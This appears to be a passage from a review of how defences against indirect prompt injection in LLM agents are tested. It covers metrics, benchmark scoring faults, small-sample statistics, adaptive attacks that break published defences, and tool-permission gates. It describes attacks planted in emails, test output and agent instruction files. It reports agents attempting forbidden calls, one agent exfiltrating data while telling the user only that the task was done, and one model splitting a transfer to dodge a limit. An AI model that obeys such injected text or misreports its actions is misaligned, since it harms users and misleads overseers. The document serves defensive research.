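The standard attack is also becoming outdated. Kodathala ran it on two 2026 models without any defence, and it succeeded on none of the 20 pairs with either model. A gate can't lower a success rate that is already zero, so its only measurable effects are the calls it refuses and the legitimate work it prevents.

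### Five measures on one invented run

Suppose an email assistant has tools to read mail, send mail and make payments, although its role doesn't cover payments. A call check blocks all payments, and any email to an address that isn't on an approved list. The tester runs ten legitimate trials and ten attack trials.

In the legitimate trials, the assistant completes seven tasks. In an eighth, every tool it needs runs, but the summary it writes is wrong. In the remaining two, the gate refuses an email to a new contact and the task fails. The attack trials go as follows:

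| What the model does | Trials | What the gate does | Attacker's goal achieved | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the injection | 4 | Nothing to refuse | 0 | 3 |
| Proposes a payment to the attacker | 3 | Refuses | 0 | 1 |
| Proposes an email to an unapproved address | 2 | Refuses | 0 | 1 |
| Proposes an email to an approved mailbox that the attacker can read | 1 | Allows | 1 | 1 |

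The attack success rate is

$$\frac{\text{attack trials in which the attacker's goal is achieved}}{\text{all attack trials}} = \frac{1}{10} = 10\%.$$

Benign utility uses the trials without an attack:

$$\frac{\text{legitimate trials in which the user's task is completed}}{\text{all legitimate trials}} = \frac{7}{10} = 70\%.$$

Utility under attack asks the same question of the attack trials:

$$\frac{\text{attack trials in which the user's task is completed}}{\text{all attack trials}} = \frac{6}{10} = 60\%.$$

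Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) define utility under attack this way in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. Debenedetti and colleagues also require that the attack has no side effects, which excludes the trial in which the assistant did both the user's task and the attacker's, and lowers the result to 50%. Under the looser definition, one trial can count towards both utility and attack success, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%.

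The unauthorised invocation rate comes from Uppala:

$$\frac{\text{attack trials in which the model selects a tool outside its role}}{\text{all attack trials}} = \frac{3}{10} = 30\%.$$

It counts the three proposed payments, even though none ran, but leaves out the three emails to the attacker because the sending tool is within the assistant's role. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for systems of several agents, separates attempted unauthorised actions from executed ones. It reports both the number of unauthorised calls and the share of tasks with at least one, so an agent that retries a forbidden call many times doesn't dominate the result.

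Shaw defines the false rejection rate through the tools that a legitimate task requires:

$$1 - \frac{\text{legitimate trials in which every required tool runs}}{\text{all legitimate trials}} = 1 - \frac{8}{10} = 20\%.$$

The trial with the wrong summary lowers benign utility but doesn't raise this rate, since all its tools ran. Despite its name, the rate can rise without a gate rejecting anything, because a model that forgets to call a required tool also raises it. One of Shaw's models scored 7.7% with no gate. A gate's contribution to the rate is therefore the difference between the same model's rates with and without it.

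A test needs at least one measure of attacks and one of legitimate work. In *CT0* (2026), a study of language models for cybersecurity, two model-based guards had similar results against attacks, letting 4 and 2 of 64 succeed, compared with 16 with no guard. But the agent completed only 13 of 32 legitimate tasks with the first guard and 22 with the second, compared with 23 with no guard. Shaw also averages the share of attacks that fail with the share of legitimate trials in which every required tool runs. That average can hide a useless agent, because a gate that refuses every call still scores 50%.

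### What counts as a success

Some studies count an attack as successful when the model attempts the call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) does this, and its test software stops anything from leaving the system. By that definition, the attack success rate in the invented run would be 60% instead of 10%. Both rates are useful, but the 60% describes the model alone and the 10% describes the model and gate together.

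The rate of attempted violations can't be converted into the rate of violations that take effect. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested, without any injection, whether Llama 3.1 followed rules such as a limit on transfers. In one set of 100 scenarios, the model attempted a forbidden call in 82% when the environment blocked such calls, and violations took effect in 41% when the environment let calls through. The model sometimes behaved differently in the two settings. In one example, it split a large transfer into two permitted ones when nothing blocked it, but attempted the whole sum when the limit was enforced.

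*Render Before Reading* reports a strict rate, which counts only trials that achieve the attacker's goal with the right arguments, and a relaxed rate, which also counts incomplete attempts. The number of trials in the denominator can vary too. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) divides by all trials, but the benchmark it uses also offers a rate that excludes malformed outputs. If two of the ten attack trials in the invented run had produced malformed outputs, excluding them would raise the rate from 10% to 12.5%.

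### Test settings that change the result

Testers can often require a model to call a tool on every turn. Uppala did this in the main experiment, which used 200 misleading requests that made a forbidden tool look like the best fit. This probably raises the unauthorised invocation rate, because the model can't decline to call a tool. In a second experiment, Uppala let the model choose whether to call a tool and included 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool for 99% of them, but this result can't be used to correct the rate for the original 200 because the requests were different. Uppala also put the attacks in the user's message rather than in content the agent read, so the results don't measure rates of indirect injection.

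The system prompt can affect test results as much as the attack does. In trials reported in *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero with AgentDojo's default prompt. But the transcripts showed that the model often put off financial actions when details were missing. *Render Before Reading* therefore used a prompt telling the model that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. A tester who kept the default prompt might have mistaken this hesitation for security provided by the model or a gate.

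Models normally pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* sets the temperature to zero, which makes the model favour the most likely token and gives more repeatable results. Shaw does the equivalent where the provider permits it. But a single run at zero can't show how often an agent deployed at a higher temperature would fail.

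Kodathala ran each scenario in the main model comparison five times, at temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted it as an attempt if any run contained the dangerous call. This is a worst-case measure, as Kodathala makes clear, and it can be much higher than the chance of failure in one run. If each run independently had a 20% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in five would be

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

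*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Success rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, success would have reached about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred, so some cases presumably resist repeated attempts far better than others. The measured rates for repeated attempts are more relevant than the single-attempt rate to an operator whose agent reads thousands of emails.

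Some testers discard the attacks that fail. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* began with 22,899 attacks on a single agent, of which 649 (2.8%) succeeded. The study then tested its defences on those 649 alone, so the attack success rate against the undefended agent was 100% by construction. This saves effort, because an attack that the model ignores reveals little about a gate, but the 100% doesn't represent the agent's normal risk. If the model's behaviour varies between runs, some of the selected attacks would also fail on a second try with no defence, which makes any defence look slightly better than it is.

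The tests also differ in how real their tools are. Shaw's tests run a working database in memory, so a destructive command actually deletes records. Zhan and colleagues had GPT-4 write the tool's response during data-theft attacks and scored only the agent's next one or two outputs. Tests like theirs can show that a model follows an injection, but not whether it would still have finished the user's task.

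*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* tests its check on tool calls by replaying recorded runs and withholding the calls that the check flags, without running an agent. The paper acknowledges that this overstates security, because a live agent might find another way to the attacker's goal after a refusal. Replay also understates utility, because the agent might find another way to finish the user's task. Even a live agent in a sandbox has only the tools the tester gave it, so testing with one won't reveal a forgotten route around the tool restrictions, like the one Kodathala found in two agent runtimes.

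### Fixed and adaptive attacks

All the AgentDojo results above use fixed attacks, which were written without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, or sees its results, and revises the attack accordingly. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that a defence against any single attack is very easy to build, and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. Many later studies still used the standard attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) is one attempt to replace that attack, using a benchmark that generates its own.

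Two studies from 2025 showed how misleading tests with fixed attacks can be. Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences: three detectors, four changes to the model's input, and one form of extra training. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. The study used two small open models and assumed the attacker had full access to the weights, which an outsider doesn't have with a hosted model. The adaptive attacks also succeeded more often than the original attacks had with no defence in place. For the agent based on Llama 3, that original rate was only 9%. So part of the increase came from a stronger attack on the model, not from a weakness in the defences.

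Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. They repeatedly proposed candidate attacks, tried them, scored the results and revised the attacks. Depending on the defence, the revisions came from an optimisation algorithm, another language model or people, including more than 500 participants in a public competition.

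| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Adaptive result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra or optimised wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training against known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate models that filter text | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
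| A secret check the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 95% for MELON |

Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every scenario. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences. Also, RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly defences against users who try to get harmful content out of a model, rather than against injection.

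None of the twelve defences restricts tool calls by a fixed rule. MELON, which comes closest, runs the model a second time without the user's real request and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. The result still depends on how the model responds to the attacker's text, so an attacker can change the result by changing the text.

Rewording an injection can't make a fixed rule allow a forbidden call, so an adaptive attacker has to look for a harmful call that the rule permits, or a route that avoids the gate. An adaptive test of a gate should therefore vary the attacker's goal as well as the wording, but AgentDojo's goals are fixed. An attacker can also target any language model that the gate uses. Progent, for example, checks each call against written rules, which a language model can generate, and the Progent paper includes adaptive attacks against that model.

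Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for gates still comes from fixed attacks, as it once did for defences that were later broken. They tested Progent on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three runs, Progent cut the fixed attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-written adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is mildly encouraging, but the adaptive attack used a single template and may have done worse than the fixed one just because it was a poor attack.

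*guardscope*, a November 2026 study of which actions such controls check, calls this the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. That seems slightly too strong, since *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* reports a 40-iteration adaptive test of its own gate. Independent tests of this kind are rare, however.

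## How scoring errors and small samples mislead

A weak attack can make a gate look better than it is. Faults in the test software can distort the result in either direction, and they are harder to notice because the resulting number looks ordinary. In September 2026, Shaw audited the code and data of an unnamed prompt-injection benchmark and found four such faults.

### Four faults in one benchmark

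Most of the attacks never reached the agent. Each scenario had a free-text field for the location of the attacker's text, and the software inserted the text only if the field matched one of four fixed phrases. With any other wording, it left the text out and gave no error message. This happened in 39 of the 43 attack scenarios, but the benchmark still counted them as attack trials. In those scenarios the agent saw only the default content of a shared environment, so the published result described one crude injection repeated dozens of times.

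The benchmark also counted an attack as successful if any tool on the attacker's target list ran, whatever its arguments. Suppose a user asks an agent to confirm that some suppliers are in a database, and an attacker injects an instruction to read out their bank details. Both tasks use the query tool, so an agent that ignored the injection and did what the user asked would still count as compromised.

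The third fault was counting environment errors as failures of the defence. The shared environment held only a few emails and files and one table, so many legitimate tasks required things that didn't exist. The benchmark recorded the resulting "file not found" errors as false rejections. It also recorded false rejections for a model that could not produce tool calls at all, which made it look as if the model's defence blocked everything. The false rejection rate was high even with no defence installed, which should have revealed the problem.

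The benchmark saved only percentages, not records of individual calls, so nobody could find the other faults from its reports. The published significance statistics used counts reconstructed from rounded percentages.

Shaw measured two of the faults by scoring the same recorded runs twice. Over 258 attack runs, the tool-name rule gives an attack success rate of 21.7%, and a rule that checks arguments gives 1.2%. Over 282 legitimate runs, the false rejection rate falls from 10.3% to 6.7% after excluding failures caused by the environment or by the model's lack of ability. The old benchmark kept no recordings, so these runs come from Shaw's replacement for it. The 21.7% is therefore the result of tool-name scoring on the new scenarios, not a result from the old benchmark. The size of the tool-name rule's error depends on how often the attacker and the user need the same tool.

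The largest correction concerns Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Its attack success rate was 62.8% in the old benchmark, but none of 43 attacks succeeded in the new one. Shaw attributes the gap largely to undelivered injections and tool-name scoring. That is plausible, but the two figures come from different runs with different attacks, and the crude injection in the old environment may actually have worked some of the time. Without the old records, nobody can tell how much of the 62.8% was false.

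### A harness that rejects unusable scenarios

A scenario can run without errors and still measure nothing. In Shaw's replacement, each scenario has its own mailbox, files and database tables, an exact address for the injected text, and a condition that defines the attacker's success. The condition covers arguments as well as the tool, for example an email whose recipient contains the attacker's domain, and only an executed call can satisfy it. Before any model runs, the software refuses to load a set of scenarios if:

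- the address for an injection doesn't exist;
- the attacker's condition names a tool or a database column that doesn't exist;
- the injection sits somewhere the legitimate task will never read;
- the environment lacks something the legitimate task requires.

The harness records every call, its arguments and result, and which gate, if any, blocked it. These records distinguish attacks that a gate stopped from attacks the model never attempted. The harness also checks whether the legitimate tools ran during attack trials, because a gate can stop an attack by preventing the agent from doing anything.

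A separate set of ten trivial tasks tests whether a model can call tools at all. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten, so Shaw calls its security unmeasurable. Gemma 4 12B passed all ten, although an earlier report had put its false rejection rate at 100% and attributed this to the model.

The harness still judges legitimate work by which tools ran, so Shaw has removed tool-name scoring only for attacks.

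### Results with each gate

Shaw tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with the three gates described earlier: TypeChecker, which applies fixed rules to arguments; CapabilityRouter, which shows the model only the tools that the request seems to need; and LLMJudge, which uses a second model to check each call. Shaw tested Llama 3.1 8B with only the router and on fewer legitimate tasks. The table gives Shaw's percentages as counts.

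| Model | Gate | Successful attacks | 95% interval | Legitimate tasks where a required tool did not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | None | 1 of 43 | 0.4% to 12.1% | 4 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | TypeChecker | 1 of 43 | 0.4% to 12.1% | 3 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | CapabilityRouter | 0 of 43 | 0% to 8.2% | 3 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | LLMJudge | 1 of 43 | 0.4% to 12.1% | 6 of 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0 of 43 | 0% to 8.2% | 1 of 12 |
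| Llama 3.1 8B | CapabilityRouter | 0 of 43 | 0% to 8.2% | 2 of 12 |

On GPT-5.6 Terra, the gates differ by at most one attack and three legitimate tasks. Shaw found no statistically significant difference in attack success between any gate and no gate, and says that naming a winner from these data "would be noise", even though the router's results look best. The judge made 367 decisions, blocked 6% of the legitimate calls and let the one successful attack through. In that attack, the agent sent the data out and told the user only that the task was done.

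Llama read the injected text in 41 of the 43 attacks and completed the legitimate part of the task in 72% of them, so incapacity doesn't explain its score of zero. The router had no successful attacks to stop, and one more legitimate task failed with it in place. Shaw concludes that the router over-restricts tasks that need several tools. This fits the router's design, but one extra failure is weak evidence. Shaw also attributes the entire false rejection rate of capable models to the defence, which can't be right because five legitimate tasks failed with no gate installed.

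Shaw acknowledges that the tests cover one domain with five tools, that the simulated environments lack the noise of real ones, and that nobody adapted the attacks to the gates. The zero for Llama in a valid test contradicts the earlier claim of severe vulnerability, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. The audit covers a single benchmark, and Shaw leaves open how common the four faults are elsewhere.

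Scoring errors affect more than one benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that Agent Security Bench, a widely used test, added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When they let GPT-4o choose freely from the same tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrote information that the user's task needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could complete it. Another check required a recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right message and then an extra one failed. Fixing such problems raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2% with no defence. On the original version, a gate that blocked the extra message could get credit for rescuing a task that the agent had already completed.

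### When a refused call counts as a success

AgentDojo usually scores an attack by its effect on the environment. For one Slack goal, in which the attacker wants the agent to invite an outsider, add that person to a channel and then remove them, it instead scores the calls the agent attempts. The attack therefore counts as a success even if a gate refuses every call.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, corrected for this when they tested FORGE, which applies written rules to each call and to a record of what influenced it. Their effect-based score counts an attack as failed if the policy denied every identifiable attacker call, keeps those runs in the denominator, and leaves every other AgentDojo score unchanged. They ran GPT-4o through 4,745 attacks in each configuration. One policy copied the FIDES approach of labelling the model's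 whole context, while the other checked where individual arguments came from.

| Policy | User's request repeated after tool calls | Successes, AgentDojo's score | Successes, effect-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES labels | No | 69 (1.5%) | 46 (1.0%) |
| FIDES labels | Yes | 30 (0.6%) | 12 (0.3%) |
| Origin of arguments | No | 80 (1.7%) | 40 (0.8%) |
| Origin of arguments | Yes | 43 (0.9%) | 10 (0.2%) |

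When the request is repeated, switching from one score to the other reverses the order of the two policies, though the differences are within the variation between runs. With no gate, the two scores are the same (25.2%, or 14.1% with the request repeated) because no calls were refused.

A raw count of successes is a poor measure of a gate. Of the 80 successes in the third row, only three were harmful calls that the policy let through. These were hotel bookings for dates the user had requested, and the policy had no rule about price or rating. In 40 others, the gate had refused every attacker call. In 36, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which needs no tool call. The remaining one was a malformed call that the test software scored as a success by convention.

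Palumbo and colleagues built both the gate and the corrected score that makes it look better, which is a reason for caution. But the correction affects only one goal, they took the calls for that goal from the benchmark's own reference solution, and they publish both the original and corrected scores.

An executed call can also fall short of the attacker's goal. *SecureGARD* (2026) traced 477 attacked AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o-mini under its own defence. The model proposed an action that served the attacker in 38 runs (8.0%) and the action ran in 26 (5.5%), but the attacker's full goal was never met. The official attack success rate is therefore zero, even though the gate allowed those 26 actions and an operator might object to some of them. Scored successes in Agent Security Bench can be ambiguous too. According to *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*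 (2026), between 5% and 28% of them include a refusal by the agent somewhere in the run, though for a gate, whether the harmful tool ran matters more than what the agent said.

A gate's log records decisions, not effects, so testers can't tell from the log alone whether an attack succeeded. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) asked a coding agent to upload a report to an approved service, and judged the outcome from saved files and the requests that the service received. One gate checked the destination but not the content, so it approved a request that also contained a secret, which its log would record as a correctly authorised call. Even with this method, the detector missed three disclosures in a separate set of 72 runs.

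### What no successes in 43 trials can show

When a test finds no successful attacks, the true rate may still be above zero. The textbook 95% interval for an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials is

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad z \approx 1.96.$$

A confidence interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT) shrinks to a single point at zero when the observed rate $\hat p$ is 0, "implying certainty simply because no events were observed" (*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, 2026). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

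The Wilson interval, which Shaw uses, avoids the problem by calculating the spread from each candidate rate $p$ instead of from the observed one. It keeps every $p$ for which the observation lies within $z$ standard errors. For zero successes, that means

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}} \le z.$$

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives $np \le z^2(1-p)$, and so

$$p \le \frac{z^2}{n+z^2}.$$

O'Neill (2021), in *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval*, gives the same result, with $z^2 \approx 3.841$ for 95% confidence. For 43 trials, the upper end of the interval is $3.841/46.841$, or about 8.2%. For 200 trials, it is about 1.9%. It falls below 1% at 381 trials.

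This puts the router's result on GPT-5.6 Terra in perspective. Suppose the true attack success rate were one in 43 and the router did nothing at all. The chance of seeing no successes in 43 trials would still be

$$\left(\frac{42}{43}\right)^{43} \approx 36\%.$$

Showing that a gate works better than no gate is harder than bounding a single success rate. Shaw used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely chance alone would be to split the successes at least this unevenly between two groups. With 43 trials in each group and no successes in the gated group, the ungated group needs at least six successes (14%) for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

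Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Shaw calculated that detecting a fall from 60% to 35% with 80% power would take 62 attack scenarios per condition, more than the 43 available. Small rates require far larger samples, and detecting a fall from 2.3% to zero with the same power would take about 340 scenarios per condition. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), a study of instructions planted in an agent's long-term memory, reports a power of only 21% for telling 10% from zero with 40 runs per condition. At a true rate of 10%, 40 runs produce four successes on average and seldom the six needed for the test to detect a difference.

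These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario are not. The first experiment by Singh and Srinivasa had 110 runs from only 11 tasks, each run twice in five configurations at temperature zero. Each configuration faced seven different attacks, or 14 attack runs. If none had succeeded, the upper end of the interval would be 22% when counting all 14 runs as independent, and 35% when counting only the seven attacks. Leong similarly treats 40 repetitions at temperature zero as a measure of how stable one result is, not as a sample of possible attacks. These intervals also don't account for an attacker who changes tactics.

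### Models that already resist

A gateway can do little to lower the attack success rate when attacks already fail without it, as they did against the two 2026 models that Kodathala tested. The gateway refused seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced benign utility from 100% to 80% on both models. Kodathala concludes that, on this test, the gateway does more harm than good for a model that already resists every attack. The seven refusals are better evidence of what the gateway does than the unchanged attack success rate.

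Researchers can look for more vulnerable models instead. Leong left two Claude models out of the main comparison of defences because neither had carried out the attack when undefended. Shaw planned to get the more informative comparisons from models with higher baselines, but Llama's corrected baseline turned out to be zero.

A baseline leak rate of zero needs checking before it is taken as evidence that a model resists injection, as Leong's own experiments show. In a first screening of 21 models, none of 210 runs leaked data, but the document store that should have held the malicious instructions was empty. With the documents loaded, three of the Gemini models leaked data in 1, 5 and 10 runs out of 10. A bug in the memory tool also hid GPT-5.1's vulnerability. The model leaked data in none of ten runs with the bug and in all ten without it.

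In the third case, nothing malfunctioned, but the original task gave the models little opportunity to leak data. When the user asked only for a draft email, three models leaked nothing in 40 runs each, but they also sent almost no email. When a follow-up supplied the content and asked them to send it, they leaked data in 20, 5 and 6 runs out of 20.

### Zeros that follow from the design

The effect of a fixed rule against payments doesn't depend on the model, so further trials with a model only check that the developers implemented the rule correctly and that every payment passes through it. They don't make the prediction of zero payments more precise.

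In the tests by Palumbo and colleagues with the user's request repeated, the two policies refused all 177 calls that served the Slack goal described above. A fixed rule gives the same answer each time it receives the same call in the same circumstances, so it has no failure rate of the kind that random trials estimate. The upper limit of 2.1% that 177 random trials without a miss would give therefore doesn't apply. The defence depends on whether any form of the call, or any route around the gate, gets through.

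A tester can look for such gaps without a language model by sending forbidden calls straight to the gate, varying the form of their arguments, and trying every other route to the same tool. A single forbidden call that runs reveals a bug. The tester also needs trials with a model to learn how often it attempts forbidden calls, whether it finds a harmful call that the rules permit, and how much legitimate work it can still finish.

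CapabilityRouter needs two kinds of test. If it withholds the email-sending tool and the software refuses calls to withheld tools, no email can be sent, and a script can confirm this. But the router must first identify which tools the user's request requires, and it may get this wrong for new requests. Estimating how often it does so takes a large and varied sample of requests.

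## Tests of gates that shorten the tool list

An agent cannot use a tool that is missing from its list, provided the software also refuses calls to unlisted tools. How much protection this gives, and how much legitimate work it prevents, depends on who writes the list and when. An administrator can write a list for each role, or a developer for each agent, before any task arrives. Such a list has to cover everything the role or agent might need. A model can write a much shorter list for a single task, as the router in Shaw's tests does, but it has to predict from the user's request which tools the task will require.

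### Lists fixed by role

Uppala tested role-based tool lists on a registry of 507 tools from services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Each tool was labelled with a domain, such as payments or analytics. Uppala sent 200 misleading requests, each to an agent whose role covered one domain when the tool that best fitted the request belonged to another. A quarter of the requests named the forbidden operation, a quarter only implied it, a quarter claimed special authority, and a quarter put the forbidden operation after a harmless first step. When no tools were removed, the model chose from lists of 71 to 182 tools.

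The models ran under three conditions. In the first two, all tools were visible. The first had no rule about them, and the second had a system prompt that listed the permitted tools and prohibited the rest. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools. A separate experiment measured performance on 140 legitimate requests.

| Model | Condition | Forbidden tool chosen | Legitimate requests completed |
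|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No rule | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Written prohibition | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tools removed | 0% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No rule | 66.0% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Written prohibition | 4.0% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tools removed | 0% | 82.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No rule | 68.5% | 16.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Written prohibition | 11.5% | 19.3% |
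| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tools removed | 0% | 18.6% |

The paper's abstract attributes the rates from the no-rule condition to models that were told not to use the tools, but the models in that condition had no such instruction. If an analytics agent receives a refund request, sees a refund tool and has no reason to think the tool is off limits, it is just trying to help when it chooses that tool. Forcing the models to call a tool probably also raised the rates in both conditions where forbidden tools were visible.

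The written prohibition is therefore the better baseline, but its effect varied widely. When requests claimed special authority, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked a forbidden tool 96% of the time without the prohibition and 22% with it. When requests only implied the forbidden operation, Qwen's rate was 52% without the prohibition and 58% with it, so the prohibition apparently had no effect. With the prohibition, neither Llama nor Claude picked a forbidden tool in the two-step requests. Uppala concludes that compliance has no reliable relationship to a model's general capability. Three models are too few to establish that, but the results do show that an operator can't assume a written rule will work equally well on another model.

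The rates of zero result from the proxy's design, which filters tools by role regardless of the text. They therefore also apply to indirect injection, even though the tests put the misleading text in the user's own message, but the other rates don't.

The results on legitimate requests are harder to interpret. The proxy refused no permitted call, so any drop in completed requests came from how the models behaved with a shorter list. Llama did better with fewer tools. Qwen completed 15 fewer of the 140 requests than it did with no rule, but that difference could be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fewer than a fifth of the requests in every condition, so the gate can't be the main reason for its low score.

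Removing the right tool can also lead a model to use a wrong one. Uppala tested 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy, and the models were free to call nothing. With the forbidden tools removed, Llama still called a tool in 71% of cases and Qwen in 14%. With the written prohibition, the figures were 87% and 65%, so removal helped both models. But a permitted call can still do damage if it is wrong for the task, and the unauthorised invocation rate does not include such calls.

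A role-based list also leaves the attacker every tool within the role. An email assistant normally has permission to send email, so this gate cannot prevent an injection from making it send one.

### Tools divided between two agents

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* addresses this problem by splitting the work between two agents. A reading agent summarises the email, and an acting agent, which sees only the summary, has the sending tool.

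The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Of 22,899 attacks, 649 had succeeded against a single undefended agent running GPT-5 mini, and the study tested its defences on those 649.

| Arrangement | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 of 649, by selection |
| One agent, summary in a fixed format | 92 (14.2%) |
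| Two agents, free-form summary | 2 (0.3%) |
| Two agents, summary in a fixed format | 0 |

The summary is the only plausible route for the two attacks that survived the division. The agent that read the attacker's email had no way to send anything. The acting agent had the sending tool, but its only information about the email came from the summary. If the reading agent includes the attacker's request in its summary, the acting agent can mistake that request for part of its task and carry it out. The study gives almost no detail about the two cases, except that they occurred in the two simplest scenarios, where the assistant had to summarise two or ten emails.

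Attack text passed through the summary far more often than the two successful attacks suggest. In the version with a fixed format, a pattern-matching validator flagged injected content in 63.7% of summaries. It recorded these cases without blocking them, yet none of the attacks on this version succeeded. Without the tool, the reading agent cannot send anything, but the acting agent could still follow a request passed on in a summary. Whether it does so depends on GPT-5 mini, so the paper goes too far in claiming that the defence holds however convincing an injection is.

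The fixed format may not have helped once the tools were divided. With 649 attacks in each arrangement, chance alone would put both failures in the same arrangement about half the time. The format did help the single agent, but 49 of its 92 failures came from the 173 attacks that tried to steal data. An attacker can still put a request into a free-text field such as the body summary.

Participants in the challenge wrote their attacks against a single agent, so nobody had tried to make an instruction survive summarisation. The study also doesn't report benign utility, so it can't show whether the acting agent could still write a good reply from a four-field summary. Writing replies is the main reason to keep a sending tool in the system, because the developer can leave the tool out if the user only wants a summary.

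### One list for the task or one for each agent

Agents that work together can share one list of permissions or each have their own. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) compared the two arrangements on coding agents in *Authority Is Not a String*. Their system, CapScope, is strictly speaking a call check, because the agents still see tools they may not use. It is included here because the experiment varied each agent's permissions while keeping the model, the tasks and the division of labour the same.

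Suppose an orchestrator receives a request to fix a bug and delegates it to three agents. A runner executes the failing tests, a patcher edits the code, and a verifier runs the tests again. An attacker has planted an instruction in the test output, telling the runner to change a source file. A tool list for the whole task has to permit edits to source files, because the fix requires them. If all the agents share that list, the runner may make the attacker's edit. If each agent has its own list, only the patcher can edit source files, and it has not seen the test output.

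CapScope writes the lists in two stages. Before any agent opens a file, a model is given the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts what the task will need to read, write and run. Ordinary code checks this prediction and fixes it as an upper limit. When the orchestrator later delegates a step to an agent, it proposes permissions for that agent, and the software discards any that exceed the limit. The tests did not cover injections in the file names themselves, which are also possible.

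The researchers used five small Python repair tasks and planted the attack in five places: a README, an instruction file for agents, a skill file, a source comment and the test output. They ran each combination three times under each of four rules, using the hosted model Qwen3.5-Flash.

| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
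| General list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| Task-specific list shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| Separate list for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The general list covered familiar dangers such as deleting directories or opening password files. It barely helped, because the attacks involved ordinary actions inside the project that the repair didn't need. Dividing the permissions cut successful attacks from 33 to 3 without reducing completed repairs. The 75 runs per rule come from only five repairs, so they are far from independent, but the difference is too large to be explained by that.

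The agents did not become much better at recognising attacks. With separate lists, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 of 75 runs, and in 27 of those it tried repeatedly. These retries probably account for some of the extra time. An operator who looked only at executed calls would miss how often the agents tried to follow the attacker's instructions.

All three successful attacks came through the instruction file, which the orchestrator reads. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways such an attack can work. The orchestrator may grant a step more access than it needs, such as write access to a whole directory instead of one file. Or the planted text may influence the instructions the orchestrator writes for another agent, and with them the permissions that agent receives. Neither route can grant permissions beyond the frozen limit, but that limit includes everything the repair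 requires. As in the email study, an agent without the right permissions passes the attacker's text to an agent that has them.

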